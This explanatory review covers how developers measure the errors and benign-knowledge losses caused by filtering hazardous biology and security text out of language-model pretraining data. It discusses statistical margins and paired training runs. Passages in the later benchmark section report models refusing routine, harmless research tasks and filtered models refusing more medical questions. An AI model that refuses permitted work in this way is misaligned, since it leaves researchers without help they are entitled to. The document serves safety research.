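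### Keyword lists in earlier corpora

Developers who used keyword lists to remove obscenity had already deleted a lot of harmless text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus made from a 2019 web crawl. C4's creators had deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

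The list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but it reduced the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The deleted documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, so this kind of rule is more likely to remove long documents. The biology filter's two-word rule has the same bias, and its 8.42% is also a share of documents, so the filter may have removed a larger share of the text.

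Dodge and colleagues then sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted documents into 50 clusters with similar vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. The remaining 69% of documents may not all be false positives, because a page in a political cluster can still be obscene. To check for false positives, the team read small samples of deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual.

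Using a statistical model of dialect, Dodge and colleagues estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect model was trained on tweets and probably makes many mistakes on web pages, but only very large errors could produce a gap of this size. The average loss was 8%, which shows that a filter can remove few documents overall and still remove much of a small group of texts. The same could happen to a small scientific field whose vocabulary overlaps with a list of hazardous terms. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using such lists on web text.

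In biology, the share of documents removed depends heavily on the breadth of the list. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, applied three lists to a collection of research articles on coronaviruses. A short list chosen for precision removed 0.46% of the articles, a list of biosafety terms compiled by people removed 20.87%, and a comprehensive list that merged several sources removed 70.40%. Nobody had labelled the articles, so we can't tell from these figures how many deletions were mistakes, but it seems unlikely that 70% of coronavirus research is hazardous.

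Meng and Zhang also used the lists to screen 60 labelled prompts, half of them harmful. The short list caught 13 harmful prompts and blocked one safe one. The middle list caught 18 and blocked two. The longest caught 22 and blocked 13, so it caught four more harmful prompts than the middle list but blocked eleven more safe ones. The sample is tiny, and prompts are much shorter than documents, but the last few terms in a broad keyword list often add little recall and many false positives.

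### A good test score that did not carry over

Classifiers that read whole passages do better than keyword lists on test documents, as expected. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of detecting the weapons-related text they wanted to remove. The method that used the most computation gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading language model, a written description of the forbidden content and asked it to flag violations. They also trained a much smaller model on labelled examples. A third method measured whether a model specialised in weapons text predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did. The methods that used the least computation relied on word-pair statistics or a list of dangerous names.

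No labelled documents were available to test the classifiers on, so the test used generated ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of it that does not refuse requests produced the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. On this test, the prompted Claude classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the small trained classifier came second with 0.94.

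Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small classifier and tried adding Claude as a second step. When they trained language models on the filtered data, the combined filter slightly raised accuracy on WMDP questions instead of reducing it, and the small classifier worked better alone. Adding the list of dangerous names to the small classifier also brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because it already caught most of the documents that contained them.

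The slight rise may be noise, but the failure to reduce accuracy is more interesting because the test had ranked Claude first. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that the boundary of harmful content may be easier to learn from examples than to describe in a prompt. The second explanation seems plausible, but the test could not have revealed the problem because it contained few difficult cases. Every document was a model's answer to an exam question, and the label depended on which exam the question came from, so a classifier could score well by recognising WMDP's typical subjects. The real corpus also contains news reports, novels, patents and badly scanned textbooks, many of which mention a dangerous subject without teaching anything about it.

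Claude also had an advantage on this test because it was judging text that it or a close variant had written. The team read samples of the real documents their filter flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. This is useful evidence about precision, but they give no counts, and reading flagged documents cannot show what the filter missed.

### Who decides which labels are correct

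Every error rate is measured against labels assumed to be correct. In the tests above, the labels came from experts who selected papers, from language models, or from the source of an exam question, and each of these can be wrong in ways the test does not detect.

WMDP's collection of benign papers leaves out any that contain keywords related to the hazardous topics. This keeps hazardous papers out of the collection, but it also excludes the benign papers that a filter is most likely to delete, such as studies of how to detect an influenza outbreak. The 53% false-positive rate measured for the keyword list may therefore understate the rate in the fields closest to the hazard. The hazardous labels are also coarse, since they cover whole papers that Lee and colleagues found to contain a mix of hazardous and benign content.

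Labels from a language model create a further problem if the classifier learns from the same model. Two labellers that are each right 90% of the time agree on 80% of documents if they never make a mistake on the same document, and on 100% if they make all their mistakes on the same ones. Testing one against the other therefore gives the highest score when their mistakes coincide.

In the filter of O'Brien and colleagues, Llama 3.3 proposed the keywords, confirmed them, and labelled the web pages used to train and test the classifier. Suppose that it labels 114 of 1,000 flagged pages hazardous, but only 60 of those are hazardous, because it tends to misclassify news about vaccines as virology. A classifier that reproduced its labels perfectly would have a measured precision of 100% and a true precision of 53%. If a better classifier labelled the vaccine stories harmless, the test would count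 them as 54 false negatives.

Testing a classifier against labels from a different system exposes some of these errors, because systems built for the same purpose can disagree widely. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran three toxicity classifiers on sentences from the web that mention people. One, Profanity Check, flagged 2,155 sentences, and another, based on the FastText method, flagged 2,649. Profanity Check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged, so about three quarters of the sentences flagged by either were flagged by only one of them. The study has no correct labels, so it does not show which classifier was right. But a developer who used either classifier's labels to test the other would conclude that the other was very inaccurate.

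Experts may also disagree about what counts as hazardous. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of 542 expert-written or expert-selected prompts for testing when models refuse, divides biology into three groups. The first and narrowest contains topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, the second contains biomedical research that could be misused, and the third contains related biology that is benign and useful. A filter that deletes two documents from the first group, 28 from the second and 70 from the third has a precision of 2% if only the first group counts as hazardous and 30% if the second does too. An error rate therefore means little unless the developer states which definition was used.

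Experts could check a filter on real text without labelling a whole corpus. They could estimate the keyword list's precision to within about three percentage points by labelling 400 randomly chosen pages that it had flagged. Estimating recall takes more work, because the list left about 375 million pretraining documents unflagged. If the experts read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing hazardous, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand was hazardous, or at most about 375,000 documents. If the list had caught 3.9 million hazardous documents, as estimated from Llama's labels, its recall would then be at least 91%.

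Outsiders can rarely check a sample of the pages that a filter removed from a commercial model's training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now tend to publish neither their filtering code nor its results. Even a developer with full access would need separate samples from small fields such as veterinary virology, because 400 pages drawn from everything the filter removed might include only one or two from such a field.

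## How retained knowledge is measured

To find out what benign knowledge a model has lost, a developer has to test the trained model on a retain set, because the filter's error rates do not measure this. The most useful questions cover topics close to the hazard, where most false positives fall. A model that has lost part of immunology may still translate French and summarise contracts as well as before, so questions on unrelated topics can miss the loss.

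Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) argue in *RippleBench* that the usual design doesn't measure subjects that fall between the forget set and the retain set, where most of the collateral damage occurs. Researchers take the forget set from one benchmark and the retain set from a general one such as MMLU, and they rarely specify how closely the two are related.

### Distance from the hazard

The table arranges measures from published studies by subject, starting with those furthest from hazardous biology.

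| Subject | Measure | How the studies count it |
|---|---|---|
| General text and reasoning | arXiv and philosophy papers; questions about everyday situations | Benign (Rathi and Radford; O'Brien and colleagues) |
| Other sciences | Wikipedia articles on chemistry, medicine and the environment | Benign (Shilov and colleagues) |
| General biology | Papers from the biology archive bioRxiv; MMLU's school and college biology | Benign (Rathi and Radford; O'Brien and colleagues) |
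| Virology | MMLU's virology questions; virology papers | Part of the forget set (Rathi and Radford); left out (O'Brien and colleagues); kept or removed, depending on the version of the model (Roland and colleagues) |

No study in the table treats virology simply as benign knowledge to keep. Rathi and Radford had a good reason not to, since they wanted to remove medical knowledge. Roland and colleagues use a single collection of virology papers, so a poor result on it could reflect lost knowledge of vaccine research, of weapons, or of both.

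RippleBench covers the range between near and far. Rinberg and colleagues had a language model name the topic of each WMDP biology question, which gave 584 topics. For each topic they retrieved up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles with similar text, and the same language model wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article. They then calculated, for each article's subject *c*,

Δ(*c*) = accuracy of the original model on *c* − accuracy of the altered model on *c*

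and averaged Δ over all subjects at the same distance from the target. This produces a curve of losses by distance instead of a single retain score. They tested eight unlearning methods, and accuracy fell most near the target with all of them. Earlier reports had scored the same methods on MMLU and found only minimal losses.

Similar text is a rough guide to similar subject matter. The articles closest to "2001 anthrax attacks" include one on the anthrax bacterium, but also one on anthrax weaponization, which a developer would want the model to know less about. The articles closest to the one on Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military used in Vietnam, include one on an album of that name and one on the blood orange. Questions written from Wikipedia also test what an encyclopedia covers, which is less than a specialist needs.

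### How an average hides a loss

Suppose a filter lowers a model's accuracy in one MMLU subject from 60% to 30% and changes nothing else. If all 57 subjects have equal weight, the overall average falls by 30/57, or about 0.5 percentage points. If every question has equal weight and the subject has 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the model gets 30 more questions wrong and the average falls by about 0.2 points. A drop from 60.0% to 59.8% would look like no change, although the model now does little better in that subject than the 25% it would get by guessing.

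O'Brien and colleagues avoided some of this dilution by splitting MMLU. One subset, MMLU-No-Bio, contains 53 subjects, and the other, MMLU-HSC-Bio, contains only high-school and college biology. The team left virology and medical genetics out of both because they overlap heavily with the topics of WMDP's biology questions.

MMLU's virology questions overlap only partly with WMDP's questions. Where they cover the same ground, a wrong answer may mean that the filter worked, which is a fair reason to keep virology questions out of a retain set. But in the model that Lee and colleagues examined, more than half of MMLU's virology questions fell outside the region that held most of the hazardous questions. A question about when to give a measles vaccine counts as virology, and a developer would want the model to answer it.

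Because of this choice, the MMLU split can't show whether a filter aimed at text about dangerous viruses also removes the virology that doctors use. School and college biology are a poor substitute, because so many documents cover them that they are likely to remain after filtering.

The larger subset can hide a loss of medical knowledge. It excludes only four subjects, so it still contains anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine, but its average also includes law, history and philosophy. If accuracy fell by ten points in all four medical subjects, the 53-subject average would fall by less than one point. The team could have reported the medical subjects separately, and given virology and medical genetics their own score without classing them as benign or hazardous.

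### Two scales for comparing losses

A fall of three percentage points is minor for a model that scores 90% on four-option questions but serious for one that scores 34%, because guessing alone gives 25%. Chen and colleagues therefore compare only the accuracy above chance:

score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance)

A score of 1 means no loss, and a score of 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing, which gives 25% accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The score is (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8/8.7, or 0.67, so the drop of 2.9 percentage points is a 33% reduction in accuracy above guessing.

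If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and the formula's score is the proportion of its earlier knowledge that it keeps. Here *k* falls from 11.6% to 7.7%.

However, dividing by a small number magnifies noise. Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of ±0.4 points for each accuracy. If that is one standard error and the two errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 33% reduction runs from about 22% to 44%. The problem is worse for a model that scores 27% before filtering and 26% after. Its relative score would be 0.5, but the one-point difference could easily be noise.

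For prose and code, the team used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. Lower is better, so they defined the score as 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's. If perplexity rises from 10 to 10.5, the score is 0.95. A score of 0.95 on the accuracy scale is a different size of loss, because only that scale subtracts what a model could get by chance.

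Roland and colleagues measure text loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Loss falls more and more slowly as training continues, so a given gap may represent a little training or a lot. They therefore convert it into an amount of computation. They record the unfiltered model's loss on each subject about 100 times during training and fit the curve

*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−α)

where *s* is the number of training steps and *A*, *s*₀ and α are fitted constants. Solving for *s* gives the step at which the unfiltered model reached any given loss:

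*s* = (*A*/*L*)^(1/α) − *s*₀

The compute ratio is the value of *s* for the filtered model's final loss, divided by the value for the unfiltered model's final loss.

Suppose the unfiltered model finishes with a loss of 2.40 on immunology papers, the filtered model with 2.45, and *s*₀ is small enough to ignore. The compute ratio is then (2.40/2.45)^(1/α). If α is 0.1, the ratio is 0.81, so the filtered model predicts immunology papers about as well as the unfiltered model did 81% of the way through training. If α is 0.05, as it might be in a subject where loss falls more slowly, the same gap gives a ratio of 0.66.

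Even a model that had never read an immunology paper could predict many of the words in one from its knowledge of English and general science, so its ratio might be well above zero. A ratio of 0.66 therefore does not mean that the model knows 66% of immunology. Roland and colleagues suspect that this general knowledge raises the ratio most in small models, where general language accounts for most of what the unfiltered model has learned about any subject.

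### Text loss and multiple-choice accuracy

Text loss is useful for models that are too small to answer exam questions, because it can still rise when their accuracy is already no better than guessing. Shilov and colleagues' largest model had 254 million parameters, too few for meaningful results on WMDP. Rathi and Radford tried multiple-choice tests on their smaller models, but even the unfiltered versions scored too low to show whether filtering had any effect.

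But the average loss can hide much worse predictions of a few important words. In the immunology example, the increase from 2.40 to 2.45 could come entirely from an increase of 1.0 on one token in twenty. The model would then give each of those tokens little more than a third of its former probability. If they were the names of proteins and cell types, the model might be of little use to an immunologist. Roland and colleagues show this pattern in a sentence about herpesvirus. With virology removed, the loss rose on words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly at all on ordinary ones. They chose the sentence as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. Rathi and Radford reduce the problem by removing unrelated tokens from their test texts before measuring.

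Text loss can also exaggerate what a model has lost. After Shilov and colleagues delete part of a network, the remaining network may give some words an extremely low probability because it rarely had to produce them. They therefore train a small correction to the word probabilities before measuring loss. They also check the loss on individual tokens, and find that it rises across biology text and not just in a few extreme cases. Rathi and Radford also object that text loss favours loss masking, because masking acts directly on that loss.

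Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can pick out a fact, regardless of how well it imitates the style of a research paper. But the model needs to be familiar with the format, and a filter might delete many of the exam questions it would have learned the format from. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents. Accuracy on hazardous questions rose by about two points in both, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the gap between them.

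Neither measure shows whether a model can explain something or work through a problem. Rathi and Radford tested the medical knowledge they wanted to remove by having their largest models answer health questions in prose and having another language model grade the answers for relevance, coherence and correctness. They tested benign ability with general, non-medical instructions, so they never tested written answers about biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep.

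### Guessing from the answer options

A model can often pick the right option on a multiple-choice question without knowing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They also gave three larger models the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, so the team removed those and used the remaining 868 as a more robust test.

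The researchers made a second version of the test in which the model is given each answer option separately. They calculated the probability the model assigns to each option, adjusted it for length, and counted the most probable option as the model's choice. This doesn't work for questions with options like "all of the above", so they dropped 197 questions and kept 1,076.

Some of the 405 questions probably test knowledge. One asks what an enzyme does in influenza viruses, and only one of the options is true of that enzyme. A model that knows virology could choose that option without seeing the question. The strictest filter lowered accuracy on these questions from 73% to 49%, which would be surprising if models were answering them only with test-taking tricks.

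When a model can answer questions in a retain set through shortcuts, its score can understate how much knowledge it has lost. Suppose that shortcuts alone give 46% on a biology test and that filtering lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 53%. On Chen and colleagues' scale, which measures accuracy above the 25% expected by chance, the model keeps 28/35 of its score, or 80%. Measured above the 46% it could get without any biology, it keeps only 7/14, or half. O'Brien and colleagues removed guessable questions from the hazardous test but used the standard MMLU to measure retention, so they tested removal more strictly.

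### Replacement text

Researchers usually replace the deleted text so that the filtered and unfiltered models train for equally long. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text, and Chen and colleagues drew extra documents from a larger pool. The replacement text also gives the filtered model extra training on the kinds of text the filter left in.

Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in Shilov and colleagues' corpus, so deleting it and training for the same number of steps gave the other subjects nearly 4% more training. The models trained with their weak and strict filters both predicted general text better than the unfiltered model did. But the weakly filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one on chemistry, medicine and the environment, even though the filter had kept the articles on those subjects.

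An unchanged benign score may combine a loss from the deleted text with a gain from its replacement. The comparison is still fair for a developer with a fixed training budget, who mostly cares about the net effect. To measure how much the deleted documents contributed, a researcher would also need a model trained on a corpus in which the same amount of randomly chosen text was replaced with the same kind of material.

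Replacement text can also favour the subjects most at risk. For one of their filters, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted annealing documents with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had labelled harmless, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. The filtered model therefore got extra text of the kind that filters tend to remove by mistake, which could raise its biology score. A developer could use the same method to limit collateral loss, but it makes the harm from false positives harder to measure.

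### How large a drop could go unnoticed

Chen and colleagues report "no significant drop" on their benign tests at the threshold they highlight. This result is more reassuring if the tests could have detected even a small drop.

If a model answers half the questions correctly in an MMLU subject with 100 questions, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 7 points, so a filtered model could score 12 points lower than an unfiltered one without the difference being statistically significant.

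Both models answer the same questions, so a developer can measure the drop more precisely by counting the questions that only one model gets right. If, on a 100-question test, the filtered model misses 20 questions that the other gets right and correctly answers 10 that the other misses, the net drop is 10 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 21. If those counts are 15 and 5, the drop is still 10 points, but the interval is about 1 to 19, so the result is just statistically significant.

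A single subject's score is too noisy to detect a moderate loss, and a test must be much larger to do so. Without pairing the answers, a developer would need about 1,570 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop from around 50%. The two subjects in MMLU-HSC-Bio have about 450 questions between them, enough to measure a difference to within about 6.5 points. The whole of MMLU can be used to measure a difference to within about 1.2 points, but it would not detect the 30-point loss in a single subject, which would change the overall average by only 0.2 points.

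RippleBench has around 2,700 questions at each distance from the target, which would narrow the margin of error for a difference between two scores to about 2.7 points if the questions were independent. But each group of five questions comes from the same article, so the true margin is wider.

These calculations cover only the choice of questions. Two models trained on the same text can also differ because of their random starting weights and the order of the documents. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues scored 47% and one of their filtered models scored 54%. Removing biology is unlikely to raise a model's score on story passages by seven points, so some of that gap probably comes from the training run or the replacement text. Roland and colleagues trained most of their models three times and give 90% intervals across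 the runs, but they could train their two largest sizes only once.

A developer should report the confidence interval for the drop in score on each benign subject. Intervals of 0 to 15 points and 0 to 2 points for virology may both count as no significant drop, but only the second is evidence that the model kept its virology knowledge.

### Tests of expert work

Researchers use language models to plan experiments and work out why some fail, but exam questions test little of this. Several newer benchmarks come closer to testing these skills, although their designers mostly built them to measure danger or refusal.

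The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the language model Beam, the test has potential dual-use relevance but excludes explicitly hazardous material. A companion, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers similar laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. Developers treat a high score on such tests as a sign of risk, so a filtered model that scored poorly would look safer even if it could no longer help a vaccine laboratory find out why its cell cultures were dying.

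Models now have a lot of this ability to lose. *RefusalBench* (2026) cites a result in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in their own specialities. However, the test has only 279 questions, and 172 of them need images, which leaves 107 for a text-only model. A score of 50% on those would have a margin of error of more than nine points either way.

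LAB-Bench is a better candidate for a retain set. *BioTIER* describes it as a test of usefulness in research, with tasks such as searching the literature, understanding protocols, interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. A developer could run it on a filtered and an unfiltered model and report the results for each kind of task.

Other recent benchmarks include benign requests close to a hazard but mainly measure whether models refuse them. *BioTIER* has 144 prompts that models should always answer, some of which ask for harmless or widely known information about risky topics. *RefusalBench* tests 19 models on research prompts about human drug targets and pathogen proteins. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) includes routine research tasks, such as designing 20 short protein fragments that might bind to a given protein. Models refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, depending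 on the model and the software around it. Those that refused more routine tasks also refused more of the tasks with a hidden hazard (correlation 0.91), which suggests that they were reacting to the wording.

Refusal rates don't detect missing knowledge. The prompts used to measure them would still be useful if experts graded the answers for correctness, because people with relevant training have already judged the requests harmless.

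Defensive computer security gets even less attention in the filtering studies. Roland and colleagues measure cybersecurity knowledge by how well a model predicts research papers from arXiv. One of their example sentences defines the success rate of attacks that make a model misclassify its inputs. Predicting that sentence has little to do with finding a flaw in a program, fixing it and checking that the program still works. MMLU's computer security subject has only about 100 multiple-choice questions.

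These gaps exist partly because the models tested are small. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions, so they would fail most laboratory and security tasks with or without a filter. Rathi and Radford ask for evaluations that test capabilities as well as knowledge in models small enough for researchers to train. Until those exist, only a developer that has trained a large model both with and without a filter can find out how much the filter reduces the model's ability to do expert work.

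## Models trained with and without document filters

To measure how much benign knowledge a filter removes, a developer has to train at least two models from scratch, with the filter as the only planned difference between them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) cites two such comparisons, by O'Brien and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, and concludes that filtering can weaken a language model in one domain while leaving the others largely intact. Several of the institute's researchers worked on the O'Brien study, so the institute's assessment is not independent. The results support the conclusion fairly well for broad subjects but provide much less evidence about specialised ones.

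### Four filtered models and a baseline

O'Brien and colleagues trained every model, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used for the annealing stage, were half web pages and half richer material, including scientific papers (23% of the tokens), instructions and practice questions (17%) and Wikipedia (7%).

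The team filtered the data for each of the two training stages with either the keyword list alone (single-stage) or the list followed by the classifier at its cutoff of 0.0105 (two-stage). The combinations give four filtered models, which the table compares with a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP biology, hard-to-guess questions | WMDP biology, options scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
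|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Single-stage | Single-stage | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Single-stage | Two-stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Two-stage | Single-stage | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

The four general benchmarks are MMLU, LAMBADA and two tests of everyday common sense, PIQA and HellaSwag.

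Every filter reduced hazardous knowledge far more than general knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on each test. The filtered models kept 91% to 99% of the unfiltered model's margin above that on MMLU, but only 50% to 65% on the hard-to-guess WMDP questions. On the other WMDP test they kept at most 16%, and one scored slightly worse than guessing.

MMLU scores depended more on the annealing filter than on the pretraining filter. Models annealed with the single-stage filter scored about 43.2% with either pretraining filter. The team released one checkpoint for each pretraining filter, so the four models appear to come from two pretraining runs, each annealed in two ways. Switching from the single-stage to the two-stage annealing filter added 1.6 points after one run and 0.8 points after the other. Switching to the gentler pretraining filter left one score about the same and lowered the other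 by 0.9 points.

This is surprising, because pretraining used ten times as much text as annealing. Perhaps the annealing text matters more because it contains much more science and comes last in training. But the differences are small, and some may be due to chance.

### Which differences exceed the noise

Training each model took about 15,600 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, and the contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000. That probably explains why the table has only one run of each kind.

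Some of the error comes from the limited number of questions. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain a difference between two models of more than roughly 1.2 points on MMLU, 4.6 points on the hard-to-guess WMDP questions or 3.9 points on the other WMDP test. All the falls in hazardous knowledge exceed these margins. On MMLU, the two models with single-stage annealing lost 1.7 and 1.8 points, also more than the margin, while the other two lost 1.0 and 0.1 points, which is within it.

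The filtered models' WMDP scores are too close to rank the filters. O'Brien and colleagues say that single-stage filtering reduced hazardous knowledge the most, but its lead is well within the margin of error.

The average score on the four general benchmarks is a poor measure of the filters' effect. Three of the four filtered models had a higher average than the unfiltered model, by up to 1.8 points, mostly because LAMBADA scores varied from 47% to 54%. Without LAMBADA, the average is 59.0% for the unfiltered model and 58.3% to 59.2% for the filtered ones.

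Single training runs don't show how much two models trained on the same text would differ. An appendix gives some indication, with a second set of scores for the unfiltered model and for the filtered model with single-stage pretraining and two-stage annealing. The filtered model's scores are within about 0.2 points of the first set, but the unfiltered model scores 51.9% instead of 47.1% on LAMBADA and 45.7% instead of 44.9% on MMLU. The second set may come from a different checkpoint or different test settings.

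The discrepancy matters because all four filtered models are compared with the same baseline. The filter lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 points according to the first set of scores and by 1.0 according to the second. After the team trained both models further on multiple-choice questions, the gap was 2.0 points. So the claim that this filter did not harm general knowledge depends on which pair of scores one uses.

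The largest MMLU loss among the four models is about 2.5 points, measured against the higher baseline. That loss would be serious if it came mainly from a few subjects close to the hazard.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much more selective filter, which removed a document only if its classifier score was above 0.5. They left this model out of their grid of results, although it is the best comparison for a model trained without 8% or 9% of its documents. The weights are public, so anyone could run biology tests on both models and estimate how much knowledge the extra deletions removed.

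### Biology scores and replacement documents

High-school and college biology are the closest benign subjects that O'Brien and colleagues tested. They show the scores in a bar chart with the other MMLU subjects, without printed values. They describe the effect of filtering on general capability as minor and explicitly claim no apparent net loss in abilities outside biology. O'Brien has since said that the filters did not notably degrade the biology scores either, though a loss of five or six points on these two subjects could be mistaken for noise.

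If the filtered models did keep their knowledge of biology, part of the reason may be the replacement documents that the team used with two-stage annealing. The keyword list had flagged these documents, but the classifier had approved them.

The keyword list flagged about 8.3 million of the 89 million annealing documents. The classifier rejected 4.4 million of these and approved 3.9 million. If all the replacements came from the approved documents, each approved document appeared slightly more than twice on average in the filtered model's annealing data. Each appeared once in the unfiltered model's annealing data, and never in that of a model with single-stage annealing. The filtered model may therefore have been trained on more benign text closely related to the hazardous field during annealing than the unfiltered model was.

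Repeating the approved documents in training could protect the model's knowledge of biology, because they share so much with the deleted ones. A paper on a cattle vaccine and a paper on making a virus spread more easily both have to explain how viruses enter cells. If the filter removes the second paper, the model can learn the shared background by training on the first an extra time. This also takes little extra work, since the classifier has already sorted the documents.

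If the classifier rejected the only papers on a rare animal disease, repeating the approved papers won't restore the lost facts. Repetition also doubles the model's exposure to any hazardous document that the classifier wrongly approved. The WMDP scores don't clearly rise, but a small rise would be hard to see.

Extra biology text might also raise a model's test scores without teaching it anything true. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers to contain false information, then mixed the results into the annealing data. They expected this to suppress hazardous knowledge further, but training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the tests. Genuine papers could raise scores on a test of benign biology in the same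 way, in addition to whatever they teach.

O'Brien has said that replacing flagged documents with general biology text prevents most of the loss of benign knowledge. That may well be right, but results from the grid can't confirm it. The two-stage annealing filter deleted fewer documents than the single-stage filter, and the team also added replacements, so either change could explain the better MMLU scores. Training another model with the same two-stage filter, but with random web pages as the replacements, would help separate the two effects.

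### Anthropic's paired models

Chen and colleagues trained their models in pairs, one with the filter and one without. Their post describes the models in the main result only as medium-sized.

At the threshold the researchers highlight, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is a third of the margin above chance. They found no significant drop in performance on mathematics, general MMLU questions, prediction of prose and code, or a natural science test made up of MMLU's chemistry and biology questions.

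Stricter filtering lowered performance mainly in natural science, as false positives would be expected to do. This pattern is better evidence of collateral loss than a small fall in the overall average, because a fault affecting the whole training run should have hurt prose and code too.

Filtering lowered the mathematics scores at some thresholds and raised them at others. There is no obvious reason why filtering out weapons text would make a model better at mathematics, so these swings are probably mostly chance, perhaps with some effect from the replacement text. Results at a single threshold on the other tests, such as natural science, should therefore not count for much either, and the trend across thresholds is more trustworthy.

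It is hard to know how large a loss in natural science the team could have missed. MMLU has about 760 school and college questions in chemistry and biology. Suppose the unfiltered model answered 40% of them correctly and the filtered model 36%. In a test that did not match the two models' answers question by question, that difference would not be statistically significant. Yet filtering would have removed 4 of the 15 percentage points the model scored above guessing, or 27%. That is close to the 33% cut in hazardous knowledge, so the filter would have been barely selective.

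The 40% is invented, and the team may have had a more sensitive test. The team reports an uncertainty of only 0.4 points for accuracy on hazardous questions. WMDP has about 1,700 biology and chemistry questions, so the choice of questions alone would give a standard error of more than one point. The 0.4 therefore probably describes repeated measurements on the same questions. That is reasonable for comparing two models on a fixed test, but it does not show how well the result would carry over to new questions.

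The models also had little specialised knowledge to lose, since even the unfiltered one had learned only about 12% of the answers to the hazardous questions. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and it reached 52.8%. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size from Meta, scored 72.4% in their comparison. A filter that doesn't measurably harm a model with little knowledge of biology might still harm a more knowledgeable one.

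### Removing text that teaches caution

Some text that looks harmful has a benign use in training because it can help a model recognise harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models that another team had trained, one with toxic and harmful text and one without it. The models did about equally well on the four general benchmarks. But the filtered model was substantially easier to prompt into harmful answers with examples of compliance, and it was only slightly harder to make harmful through further training.

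A developer who looked only at the general benchmarks would conclude that this filter did no harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filters work for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or obedience, which need no special facts. The distinction is plausible, though two small models are weak evidence for it. It also fits Rathi and Radford's finding that their models refused medical questions more often after medical tokens were removed from their training text.

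### What developers disclose about released models

Companies that sell or publish large models have released much less detail about their filtering than is available for these experiments. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from 2025 in which Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic mention filtering harmful text out of pretraining data. They found that none gave precise details of what the company filtered, how it did so, how much text it removed or how it judged the result. Outsiders therefore can't work out error rates or benign losses from these documents.

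Filtering the training documents was not enough for Anthropic to do without other safeguards for Claude Opus 4. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, the company activated stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain weapons of mass destruction.

The lack of detail matters more for open-weight models because, as the AI Security Institute notes, some developers have used filtering to justify publishing the weights. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class, and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, Reuters). Moonshot has said it filtered training data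 for this purpose.

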